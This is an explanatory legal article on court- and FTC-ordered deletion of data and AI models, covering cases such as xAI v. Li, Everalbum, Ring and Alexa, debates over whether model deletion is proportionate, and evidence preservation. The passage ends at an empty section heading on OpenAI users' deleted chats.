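# Court-ordered deletion of data and AI models, and how it is certified

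## What a deletion order is and who can issue one

A deletion order is a binding instruction from a court or regulator to delete or destroy specified data, copies of it, or products made from it, which can include AI models. Courts issue such orders, for instance, in disputes over stolen trade secrets, when a company wants its files removed from someone else's computers. Regulators issue them when a company has collected or kept personal data improperly.

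In September 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a deletion order against Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI. xAI had accused Li of taking its source code as he left for a job at its rival OpenAI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted. It also forbade Li to delete any of that information himself.

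That last part makes sense because the files were evidence as well as xAI's property. If Li had deleted them himself, nobody could have established afterwards what he had held or where it had gone. xAI also had little trust in him. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI alleged that Li had changed the password to an important account a week before handing over his devices, and that it then found accounts he had not disclosed.

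Compliance with a deletion order is hard to verify because a successful deletion leaves nothing to inspect. Someone who has secretly kept a copy can sign the same statement as someone who has erased every copy. The main question about these orders is how to tell the two apart, and the answer depends partly on who issued the order and who monitors compliance.

### Injunctions from a court

An injunction is a judge's order to do something or stop doing it. The party that says it was wronged asks for one; in trade secret cases, that is most often the defendant's former employer. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Equitable Remedies in Trade Secret Litigation* (2022), a guide from a US legal research institute, sorts injunctions by timing. A party seeks temporary relief at the start of a lawsuit, often for seven to ten days. Preliminary relief comes later and often lasts until trial. Permanent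 relief follows the trial, although a "permanent" order can have an end date and a court can modify it.

These periods can be extended. The restraining order against Li ran for five weeks because both sides agreed to the longer period and the judge thought the issues complex. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a preliminary injunction in which a federal judge in California barred the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying data they had allegedly obtained from a rival while interviewing and hiring one of its employees. Because an order like that forbids destroying the data, any deletion would come later.

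At any stage, the judge weighs four factors. The party seeking the order must show that it is likely to win the case (after a trial, it has normally already won), that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order will not damage the public interest. Courts disagree about how to weigh these factors. Some treat irreparable harm as most important, others the chance of winning, and some let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker showing on another. Li's case is weak evidence of how hard the test is to pass, because his lawyer conceded at the hearing that a restraining order would be issued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

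In trade secret cases, courts get the power to order deletion, rather than only forbid use, from the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law for the states. Both let a court compel "affirmative acts to protect a trade secret", which courts have read to include forensic searches, quarantine of files and written certifications. But some judges require a stronger case to order a party to act than to order it to stop, and deletion cannot be undone. Federal courts make the party seeking an early injunction post a bond, which compensates the other side for losses such as weeks of work if the order proves to be a mistake, but money cannot restore a deleted file.

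This probably explains why early orders tend to require preserving and sealing. The Sedona Conference notes that a company with evidence that someone took its files need not describe its trade secrets in detail if it only wants the files preserved or returned. Sometimes these early measures are enough. In *Free Country v. Drennen*, a 2016 New York case, the court ordered a forensic review and cleanup, and once that was complete it refused to restrict the defendant's work further.

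Supervision is the weak point of court-ordered deletion. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court, but usually relies on the other side to report it. The Sedona guide treats heavy continuing oversight as an exception because it is expensive and burdens the court. In one such exception, in 1995, a Massachusetts federal court appointed a former FBI agent to investigate and report on compliance after finding a ten-year campaign of misconduct. Judge Lin left it to xAI to confirm deletion. xAI has the strongest reason to check thoroughly, but it also has some reason never to declare itself satisfied.

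An injunction also binds only the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone acting in concert with them, provided they have actual notice of it, under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). An order against one engineer does not by itself oblige a new employer to search its own servers. xAI sued OpenAI separately, and Judge Lin dismissed that suit in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026).

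### Consent orders with a regulator

A consent order is an order whose terms the accused party has agreed to, usually without admitting the allegations. In the United States, the most important regulator for deletion orders is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its staff investigate, draft a complaint and agree on terms with the company, and the commissioners then decide whether to accept the deal.

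The FTC can bring a case without proof if it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law or is breaking it, according to an overview of its own powers (FTC, 2025). A company that settles gives up its right to have a court review the order. The Commission then normally opens the proposed order to public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make it final.

In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum, the company behind a photo app called Ever, agreed to destroy certain users' photos, face data derived from users' images, and the models it had developed with such data. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it waived any requirement that the Commission state findings of fact. So nobody outside the agency tested the evidence, and the order reflects what Everalbum was willing to sign, which may be more or less than a judge would have imposed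 in a contested case.

Supervision of FTC orders is much firmer than in most private lawsuits. The FTC says it monitors all its orders, and its order against Everalbum lasts at least twenty years. But much of what the agency learns still comes from reports that the company writes about itself.

### A regulator's own decision

A company that refuses to settle can make the FTC prove its case. An administrative law judge, who works inside the agency, holds a hearing much like a trial, with FTC staff as prosecutors. The judge then recommends either an order to stop the practice or a dismissal. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can appeal to a federal court of appeals. The Commission needs only reason to believe that a violation occurred to start a case, but it must find that one did occur before it issues an order. The order generally becomes binding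 sixty days after the company receives it, unless the Commission or a court suspends it.

The FTC itself monitors compliance with such an order but cannot fine anyone for violating it. It has to sue, and a federal district court sets the penalty. The agency can also skip its own procedure and ask a federal court for an injunction. The judge then decides whether to grant it and can punish violations as contempt.

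In the European Union, national data protection authorities can order a company to erase personal data without going to court first.

### Erasure requests and retention schedules

Most deletion of personal data happens without an order. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase the data it holds about them, and California has a similar law. People send these requests directly to the company and don't have to show that it did anything wrong, but they can ask it to delete only their own data. A deletion order covers whatever the court or regulator names, which may be the data of every user of a product.

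Users had asked Everalbum to deactivate their accounts. The FTC later ordered the company to destroy those users' photos and videos and to swear that it had done so, which suggests that deactivation had not deleted the files.

A retention schedule is a company's timetable for discarding records, such as server logs after ninety days or email after three years. The company writes the schedule and can usually change it within legal limits. It matters here mainly because it keeps running by default, so a company that has just learned of a lawsuit can destroy evidence without anyone deciding to. Lawyers suspend the schedule with a legal hold, a duty to keep information because it may be evidence in a legal case.

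### The basic terms

A forensic image is a verified copy of a device or account, made before anyone changes anything on it. A full image also captures data the user cannot see, such as remnants of deleted files. The image is made by a forensic examiner, a specialist who copies, searches and cleans devices in a way that a court can follow. A neutral examiner answers to both sides or to the court. Once the image is stored safely, the examiner can clean the original without losing the evidence. The image is then quarantined, which means it is sealed so that it can serve as evidence but nobody can use it for anything else. A copy of the material will therefore often still exist after a party has fully obeyed a deletion order.

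Examiners recognise files by their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and almost any change, even one extra space, produces a different one. An examiner with the hashes of a thousand stolen files can therefore quickly find exact duplicates on a laptop, whatever the files are named, but will miss edited copies and screenshots. For this reason, the Sedona Conference advises courts to specify whether an examiner should look only for exact duplicates or also for variants.

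An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who accessed, copied, changed or deleted data. It can point to copies that a search of one device would miss, such as an upload to a private cloud account.

A sworn declaration is a written statement that the signer makes under penalty of perjury. In US federal matters, it requires a standard sentence, a date and a signature, but no notary. A certificate of deletion, which is a signed statement that specified material has been deleted, often takes this form. The oath adds only limited assurance because it is a crime to lie in a sworn declaration but not to make an honest mistake.

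Training data are the examples an AI model learns from, and weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the training data, so deleting the data leaves the model working as before. Some orders therefore also cover derived work product, meaning anything made from the data, and require model deletion. Model deletion is the destruction of a model because its developer trained it on improperly obtained data.

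Tracing a model back to its sources is much harder than matching files. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis of the xAI cases, argues that without deep access to the developer's training data, weights and development history, nobody may be able to tell whether a stolen piece of code contributed to a model's abilities.

### Eight steps from order to enforcement

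Carrying out a deletion order and checking the result takes eight steps. Few orders spell out all of them, though Everalbum's comes close.

1. Define the material. Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or demands. In 2020 a federal appeals court sent back a permanent injunction in a trade secret case because nobody could tell from its text exactly which acts it prohibited.

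2. Preserve the evidence. When files may soon disappear, this step jumps the queue: a court can have an expert image the devices at once and settle the details afterwards.

3. Find the copies. Much depends here on what the party under the order discloses. Li was also the subject of a criminal investigation and invoked the constitutional right against self-incrimination when xAI asked which devices and accounts he had used, as Beck Reed Riden recount.

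4. Delete. The examiner, the company's engineers or an outside service provider may do the work, and the method differs for a laptop, a cloud backup and a trained model.

5. Record what happened. Everalbum had to keep all records necessary to demonstrate its compliance.

6. Certify. Everalbum had thirty days to swear that the deactivated users' photos were gone, and ninety for the face data and models. If the law obliged it to keep something, it had to describe what it kept and why. A signer can vouch only for the copies that the search turned up.

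7. Check. The FTC can demand further sworn reports and records from Everalbum on ten days' notice, and can interview staff who agree to it. In private lawsuits, courts have sometimes ordered follow-up depositions (questioning under oath) to test whether a party did what it promised.

8. Punish breach. A party that defies an injunction faces contempt of court. A company that violates a final FTC order faces a civil penalty for each violation, but the agency must first discover the violation and then take the company to court.

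## What an order covers, from raw data to trained models

The wording of a deletion order determines what a company must find, delete and swear it has deleted. A company ordered to delete a set of files can work from a list, but one ordered to delete everything it made from those files must first work out which models, scores and backups came from them, and can get that wrong in good faith. The FTC has worded this duty very differently from case to case.

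### Four FTC orders

Cambridge Analytica was a consulting firm that used Facebook data to profile American voters. *Opinion of the Commission*, the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 ruling by Commissioner Noah Phillips, says the firm obtained data on at least 250,000 people who used a survey app and on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. The app's developer trained an algorithm on the survey answers and page "likes", then used it to predict the personalities of friends who had never taken the survey. Deleting only the raw data would have left these predictions in place, and they were much of what the firm gained.

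The FTC's *Final Order* covered the Facebook data and any "information or work product" that "originated, in whole or in part," from it, including algorithms and equations. It barred Cambridge Analytica from benefiting from this material in any way and required it to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared the material with. The FTC had good reason to ask for the list, because the developer and an affiliated company had certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data, but Phillips found that others still had it.

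The FTC's order against Everalbum, the photo app company, has separate deletion requirements for photos and videos, face embeddings, and models. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them. A face embedding is a list of numbers, computed from a picture of a face, that software can use to compare faces. The company also had to delete its "Affected Work Product", defined as any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users.

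That last definition is broad, because biometric information includes ordinary photos of identifiable people and there is no exception for users who had consented. Everalbum could therefore keep an active user's photos but not a model it had trained on them.

Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, got softer terms. The *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023), which the FTC and Ring had agreed on, covers recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and labelled for research. It also covers models developed in whole or in part from that work, but only those that Ring had identified or could reasonably identify. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible" and its chief executive named the model and gave a reasonable explanation under oath.

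The order does not define "technically infeasible". Deleting a file is nearly always feasible, so the parties presumably had something harder in mind, such as a model built into many other products. The FTC's press release about the case described the duty to delete models without either qualification.

The settlement over Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, did not require Amazon to delete any model. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for a Civil Case* alleged that Amazon kept voice recordings indefinitely by default and used them to train and improve Alexa. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) has the broadest definition of the four. Its term "Data Product" covers any model, derived data or other tool developed with the recordings, and even services that such data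 improved. But Amazon only had to stop using deleted data to create or improve these products. A sentence added "for the avoidance of doubt" allowed it to keep using those it already had.

Deleted data can be used for training only if a copy survives, so this restriction mainly serves as a second ban on using leftover copies. Amazon also paid a $25 million civil penalty, as the U.S. Department of Justice announced when the court entered the order.

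### What each wording would catch

Training a model usually produces more than one file. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken at intervals during training. They fine-tune finished models by training them further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. They also distil them by training a new and often smaller model to imitate the old one's outputs.

None of the four deletion clauses mentions any of these. The table's answers are based on the clauses' general wording, and a company's lawyers could dispute some of them.

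| | Cambridge Analytica | Everalbum | Ring | Alexa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files | All personal data from the survey app | Photos and videos of users who asked to deactivate | Recordings from before March 2018 that staff had labelled | Data that users or parents asked to delete, and children's data from long-inactive profiles |
| Embeddings and scores | Covered | Face embeddings of users who had not consented | Face embeddings from before March 2018 | Amazon can keep existing ones |
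| Checkpoints | Covered | Covered | Covered if identifiable and feasible to delete | Amazon can keep existing ones |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Covered | Very probably covered | Probably covered, with the same exceptions | Allowed if Amazon does not reuse the deleted data |
| Distilled models | Very probably covered | Arguable | Arguable | Apparently allowed |
| Copies held by customers | Firm must name the recipients | No duty to recall them | No duty to recall them | No duty to recall them |

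The definitions treat distilled models differently because they use different verbs. A model's outputs are information that "originated" in part from its training data, so a second model trained on those outputs did too. Everalbum's definition instead covers models the company developed "using" its users' biometric information. Everalbum could have argued that a distilled model wasn't trained on any user's photo. The FTC would presumably have replied that without the photos there would have been no model to imitate, and it isn't obvious who would have won.

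Lawyers can close such gaps by naming what they are worried about. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies seeking emergency orders in trade secret cases to include AI agents "developed, trained, or prompted" with the protected information. Adding "prompted" is useful because an agent can work from a stolen document in its instructions without any change to its weights, and an order about trained models would not cover that agent.

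Copies that other people hold are a harder problem, and better drafting only partly solves it. A business customer that had installed Everalbum's face recognition software before the deletion order was probably not acting "in concert" with the company, so the order would not bind it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), the most detailed critique of model deletion, gives the extreme case of models with published weights. If a court ordered Meta to delete its Llama model, the order would not reach the millions of copies that other people have downloaded.

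### A model with 10,000 unlawful images

Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million images, and 10,000 of them (0.01%) turn out to be unlawful.

Under the wording used for Cambridge Analytica or Everalbum, the company must delete the model and every model derived from it, regardless of how much the 10,000 images contributed. The result would be the same for a single image. The company might be able to keep a checkpoint saved before training reached the first unlawful image, if its records are good enough to prove which checkpoint that was.

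The Ring order's wording would produce the same result only if the company could reasonably tell that the images had gone into the model. That gives an advantage to companies that keep poor records. Under the Alexa order's wording, the company would delete the 10,000 images when their owners asked, but keep the model.

Under Wilf-Townsend's contribution-based test, a judge would roughly estimate what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If the model is worth $50 million and the images are all much alike, the unlawful ones account for about $5,000. Deleting the model would then cost the company 10,000 times what it gained from those images.

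Counting images can mislead, though. If the 10,000 images are the only scans of a rare tumor used to train a model that hospitals buy to detect that tumor, they may account for most of the model's value. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers cannot undo unlawful training afterwards, cite research suggesting that performance depends disproportionately on a small share of high-quality data. The obvious check is to retrain the model without the disputed images and compare the two versions, but that could cost about as much as the original training.

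Wilf-Townsend thinks judges will rarely need such precision. A judge can be confident that a single novel is not responsible for much of GPT-4's value without being able to calculate its contribution. This seems right for very large general models and for small specialised ones. It is less helpful for models in between, or where a company has fine-tuned a general model on unlawful data.

If the company trained first on 99,990,000 lawful images and used the 10,000 unlawful ones only for fine-tuning, those 10,000 might be what makes the final product sell. But a court would have an easier option in this case. It could order the company to delete the fine-tuned model and let it keep the earlier one. Even the "in whole or in part" rule would allow that, because the earlier model was not trained on any unlawful images.

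Compliance is much simpler to check under the "in whole or in part" rule than under a contribution test. An inspector only has to establish whether the data was used to build the model. A contribution test requires experts to estimate how much the data contributed, and the company whose model is at stake holds most of the evidence.

### The legal basis

No American statute or regulation specifically provides for model deletion, as Wilf-Townsend points out. Everyone who asks for it relies on a broader power.

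The FTC's main authority is a provision of the FTC Act that lets it order a company to stop unfair or deceptive practices. In the Cambridge Analytica ruling, Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the agency go beyond the practice it caught to prevent similar violations. He did not explain why this authority extends to ordering the destruction of algorithms, and no one argued that it doesn't. Cambridge Analytica was in bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, and its trustee did not object. Everalbum, Ring and Amazon settled and gave up their right to challenge their orders.

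In an article that Wilf-Townsend quotes, Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the FTC's authority to order the deletion of models comes from its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". The argument works well for Cambridge Analytica, which built its predictions from the harvested data. But a company that stood to lose a $50 million model over 0.01% of its training data would have a strong reason to argue in court that deletion was not reasonably tailored to the violation.

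When the FTC sues in federal court, as it did with Ring, it relies on section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section does not let courts order companies to pay over their past gains. Wilf-Townsend argues, probably correctly, that the ruling does not affect model deletion because deletion involves no payment and prevents future use. But the remedy's other name, "algorithmic disgorgement", weakens the FTC's position because disgorgement means surrendering past gains. The agency has a stronger argument when it presents deletion as a way to stop continuing harm.

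In private lawsuits, judges can order deletion under their general power to grant injunctions, using the same four factors as for any other injunction. In copyright cases, Section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act specifically lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" someone could reproduce them. The statute's older examples include printing plates and film negatives.

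A model might fall under either part. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the weights are an infringing copy because someone with the right tools can recover protected works from them, even if a filter stops ordinary users from seeing those works. This argument is plausible for works the model has memorized but much weaker for the rest. The weights might also be an "article" for making copies. That reading has some support, because Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT, a result Wilf-Townsend cites.

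Section 503(b) lets a court order destruction only "as part of a final judgment or decree" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, 2025), so a plaintiff cannot get it under this section at the start of a case. The judge may refuse it even at final judgment, and will normally apply the four factors before deciding.

Such an order also requires an infringement, and training may not be one. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of its Claude model on copyrighted books was fair use, which the law permits without the owner's consent. But he sent the company to trial over the pirated copies it had downloaded, as Fortune (2025) reported. On that reasoning, a court could order Anthropic to destroy the pirated books but not Claude. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* describes the ruling more cautiously, as protecting training at least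 where the developer obtained the works lawfully. That leaves some room to argue about models trained on pirated books.

### No contested ruling yet

No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025. That still appears to be true in late 2026, though the issue could come up in several large cases.

The most important is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which the newspaper has asked the court under section 503(b) to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. The case had not reached judgment by July 2026, when the Times and other newspapers asked the court to penalize OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and deleted evidence, according to Copyhype (2026). If the newspapers are right about the searches, outsiders may struggle to establish even whether an article went into a model.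 In September the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the court that the government had a strong interest in whether training is fair use, and cited the need to keep America's lead in AI. A judge weighing the public interest in destroying GPT models would probably hear that argument again.

The closest thing to a ruling came in March 2025, when Judge Eumi Lee, in a California federal court, refused music publishers' request to stop Anthropic from training on their lyrics while the case continued. The request covered an undefined and growing set of songs, which raised "significant concerns regarding enforceability and manageability" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, by the lawyer Su Li, concludes that the obstacle was unclear terms rather than technical impossibility. A plaintiff who wants a model destroyed, which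 was not the question before Judge Lee, will also have to say precisely which works are in it and prove ownership.

The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and unjust enrichment, a state-law claim to recover what someone has unfairly gained. The court dismissed the unjust enrichment claim in its *Opinion and Order* (2025). As Sookman explains, federal copyright law displaces such claims when they protect essentially the same rights. Utsunomiya and colleagues rely partly on unjust enrichment to argue that court orders should cover the trained model, so the decision weakens their case in American copyright disputes.

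Getty Images argued in England's High Court that Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the London company Stability AI, was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. That claim could have led to an order against the model, but the court rejected it in November 2025 because the model's weights do not store the photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training during the trial, so the judge did not have to decide whether unlawful training could justify destroying a model. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy. Getty's separate suit in California survived most of Stability AI's motion to dismiss in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

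### Is deleting the whole model proportionate?

Supporters of model deletion argue first that the alternatives are too weak. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not remove the value that YouTube's algorithm had gained from the data. Slaughter later argued more generally that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm they develop with it.

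Others emphasize harm that continues after the raw data are gone. The law professor Tiffany Li, whom Wilf-Townsend quotes, calls what remains in a model an "algorithmic shadow". A model can reveal a person's address, or predict things about people who were never in the training data. Li would make model deletion a right under privacy law, although she accepts that it could hurt small companies and discourage innovation. Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters, whom Wilf-Townsend also quotes, defend the remedy partly because it is severe. They expect it to discourage companies from taking data carelessly and to make them keep better track of what their datasets contain.

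Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that breaking the rules can make business sense if the worst that can happen is an order to delete the source files after the model has shipped. A company that trains on data without permission saves the cost of a license and gets its product to market sooner, and it would keep both advantages under such an order.

Wilf-Townsend agrees with much of this. He thinks the FTC's early orders were plausibly fair, since Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum seem to have built specialised models largely from the unlawful data. But he objects to what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. Under the FTC's formula, OpenAI could have to delete a model because it unlawfully used one 500-word blog post. Private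 plaintiffs could also use the threat of deletion to extract settlements far larger than any harm they had suffered.

The economic argument only partly answers this, because it shows that deleting the source files is too little but not that deleting the whole model is the right amount. Utsunomiya and colleagues themselves cite *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures*, a 1940 Supreme Court case, for the rule that an infringer gives up the profits attributable to the infringement. That rule supports a contribution test. Similarly, if unlawful data brought a product to market six months early, a judge could take away the head start by banning the product for six months.

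Deterrence can justify a penalty larger than the gain, because many violators are never caught. If a company has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a penalty of ten times its gain should remove the incentive to break the law. In the example above, that would be $50,000. By the same reasoning, destroying the $50 million model would be the right penalty only if the chance of getting caught were about one in 10,000. Unlawful training is hard to detect, but the chance is probably higher than that. This calculation leaves out harm to the people in the images, which could be far greater than the company's gain if the pictures were intimate or revealed where someone lived.

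The contribution test has a serious weakness too. Suppose that all 100 million images were unlawful and belonged to 10,000 photographers with 10,000 images each. Any photographer who sued alone would account for only 0.01% of the data, so every such lawsuit could fail even though the company built its model entirely from unlawful material. Wilf-Townsend suggests class actions and similar group lawsuits as the best answer, but they help only where the law lets enough of the owners sue together.

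Hutson and Winters also note that in ordinary disgorgement, the plaintiff has to offer a reasonable estimate of the wrongful gain. With a trained model, the developer has the datasets, logs and earlier checkpoints. If plaintiffs must prove without these records how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, companies will have a reason to keep as few records as possible. A court could address this by requiring the developer to prove that the unlawful data contributed little, once the plaintiff has shown that the developer used it.

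Wilf-Townsend would usually allow deletion if the unlawful data account for most of the model's value. Otherwise, he would consider how blameworthy the company was. In his view, a developer that bought a dataset after the seller vouched for it deserves more leniency than one that kept breaking the rules after warnings. His example of the second kind is Amazon, which, according to the FTC, repeatedly discovered that it had failed to delete location data and repeatedly failed to fix the problem.

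Next he would compare the hardship on each side, using an analogy from property law. When someone unknowingly builds a few inches over a neighbor's boundary, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew. But payment is a poor remedy when a model keeps exposing private information and nobody can stop it, so he would then accept deletion even if the data contributed little to the model's value.

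Finally, he would ask whether a milder order would work, such as one requiring filters on the model's outputs or further training to change its behavior. One drawback, which he does not dwell on, is that a filter has to keep working for as long as the company uses the model, including against people who try to get around it. Someone would have to keep testing it, and judges are reluctant to supervise a company for years.

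## Preserving evidence before anything is deleted

Data that someone must destroy is often the best evidence of what they did wrong, as with the source code that Li allegedly took from xAI. A folder of pirated books, for example, shows whose work a company copied, and the file dates may show when. If the company deletes the folder too soon, authors may struggle to prove their case, as the law professor Edward Lee warned in Andrews' *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*. A court can also punish the company for destroying evidence, but the company can't keep the folder forever and still obey the deletion order.

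The usual solution is to seal one copy, delete the rest, and destroy the sealed copy once nobody needs it as evidence. This can delay the final deletion by years, and someone has to remember to carry it out.

### Legal holds and lost evidence

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no judge has told it to. Lawyers carry out this duty through a legal hold. They write to the employees who probably have relevant files, tell them to delete nothing, and ask IT staff to switch off automatic deletion for the accounts concerned. Evidence on personal phones and messaging apps is the hardest to preserve because IT staff often can't control them.

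Because parties already have a duty to preserve evidence, judges want a reason before they also order it. In *OOO Brunswick Rail Mgmt. v. Sultanov*, a trade secret case, the court treated ordinary preservation as automatic once someone files a complaint, but required a further showing for anything stricter. In May 2026, a New York federal court refused a preservation order in a privacy lawsuit because the plaintiffs had not met their burden. Berman compares this result to crying wolf in *Request for Preservation Order Denied Under the "Cry Wolf" Doctrine*.

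Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies when a party loses information it should have kept because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nobody can restore or replace that information. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order only what is necessary to cure the harm. The harshest measures require a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the evidence, and even gross carelessness is not enough. With that finding, the judge can presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party, tell a jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

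A ruling of September 11, 2026 illustrates what counts as intent. The plaintiffs had sued over job cuts at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Karen Evans, a former acting head of FEMA, had created a group chat on the messaging app Signal and set it to erase messages after four weeks. On March 11, when she was already a defendant, she shortened the timer on one of her FEMA chats. She made no backup until late April. Latchem (2026), in *Noem & Rumored Lover's Top Aide Deliberately Destroyed Evidence*, reports that she took steps to delete messages a day after staff got a reminder to preserve them.

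Judge Susan Illston found "intent to deprive" and held that the plaintiffs were entitled to a presumption that the lost messages were unfavorable to the defendants. According to extracts from her ruling in Burris's *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*, she noted that Evans had once been in charge of the department's records preservation policies. Another former official, Joseph Guy, was under a court order to search his phone when he reinstalled Signal, which wiped his messages. He said he had thought someone else was preserving them, an explanation the judge said "makes little sense".

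Burris writes that Illston refused to sanction either official. IBTimes UK's *Former DHS Aide 'Should Have Known Better,' Judge Says* (2026) reports that she ordered the presumption against the defendants, which is itself a sanction under the rule, so Burris can be right only about personal penalties. The plaintiffs were also lucky that a third participant, Kara Voorhies, had turned over records showing that Evans and Guy used Signal. If all three had wiped their phones, it would have been much harder to prove that relevant messages had ever existed.

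Judges can choose among sanctions even when they find intent. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes an insurer that intentionally failed to keep emails and underwriting records. The court let the insurer keep its defenses but ordered a jury instruction about the missing evidence and made the insurer pay some of its opponent's legal fees. The Employer Handbook's *This Retaliation Lawsuit Got Deleted Literally* describes a harsher outcome, in which a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a software engineer's retaliation suit against his employer and more than $150,000 in sanctions against him and his lawyer. The problems included deleted Signal messages and a misleading forensic image of his phone.

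The rule does not penalize the loss of information that survives elsewhere, so a party can delete the original once a complete, verified copy exists.

### Sealing one copy and deleting the rest

The party first stops all deletion, including automatic deletion, and where possible stops using the devices, because ordinary use can overwrite traces of deleted files. This freeze works best without much warning. In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the individual defendants coordinated to delete Signal from their phones just before handing them over for imaging. Forensic specialists on both sides recovered none of the Signal messages the defendants had exchanged over the previous fifteen months.

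A forensic examiner then images the devices and accounts and computes a hash of each image. If the hash matches years later, the image has not changed, but the match does not show that the image was complete or that nothing had been removed from the device before the examiner received it. The examiner therefore needs to record what they copied, where they copied it from, and anything that went wrong.

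Next, a lawyer or a neutral examiner takes custody of the image. Using a party's own lawyer is usually simpler, but the other side has to trust that lawyer to keep the image intact and sealed. A neutral examiner costs more, but can stop each side from reading the other's private messages or confidential legal advice.

The examiner should check that the image opens and that its hash matches before removing the live copies, meaning those that people can still open and use. After the case and any appeals end, whoever holds the image destroys it and confirms this in writing. Until then, a sealed AI model needs especially tight security because a thief could use it immediately.

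In *Recoop LLC v. Outliers Inc.*, a trade secret lawsuit in New York, Judge Lewis Liman ordered the plaintiff, Recoop, on March 12, 2026, not to delete, wipe, recycle or otherwise alter any device or account containing its business records. Recoop also had to suspend automatic deletion and the deactivation of accounts, according to eDiscovery Today. Deactivation is easy to overlook, but closing a former employee's account can erase the mailbox.

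A neutral provider, which the two sides had to discuss and select, would then make read-only copies of company servers, cloud storage and work devices. The provider had to encrypt the copies, calculate their hashes, log everyone who handled them, and hold them in escrow on behalf of both sides. It also had to report its sources, methods, file counts and errors.

On personal devices, the provider could collect only clearly identified company material, such as Recoop email accounts and folders labelled for Recoop. This limit protects people's privacy, but the search might miss company files saved in folders with unrelated names. The judge postponed deciding what the other side could see. The order does not provide for deleting anything, so removing company material from the original devices would require a further order or an agreement.

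The FTC's order against Everalbum, a photo app company, let it keep photos, face embeddings and models past their deletion deadlines if a government agency asked for them or the law required it, including under the rules for preserving evidence in a pending lawsuit. In each sworn statement about deletion, Everalbum had to describe in detail what it was keeping and name the agency, law or court order that prevented deletion. Within thirty days after the duty to keep the material ended, it had to swear that it had deleted that material too.

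When a company names the specific obligation, the exception is fairly easy to check. If Everalbum had cited a lawsuit, the FTC could have looked up whether the case existed and when it closed. The final sworn statement also gives someone at the company a reason to remember the sealed copy.

However, the clause does not expressly require quarantine. Everalbum would have had a weak argument for continuing to sell a face recognition model it was keeping as evidence, because the exception mentions only retaining and disclosing the material. But a sentence restricting who could open the files, and for what purpose, would have settled the question.

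### OpenAI and users' deleted chats

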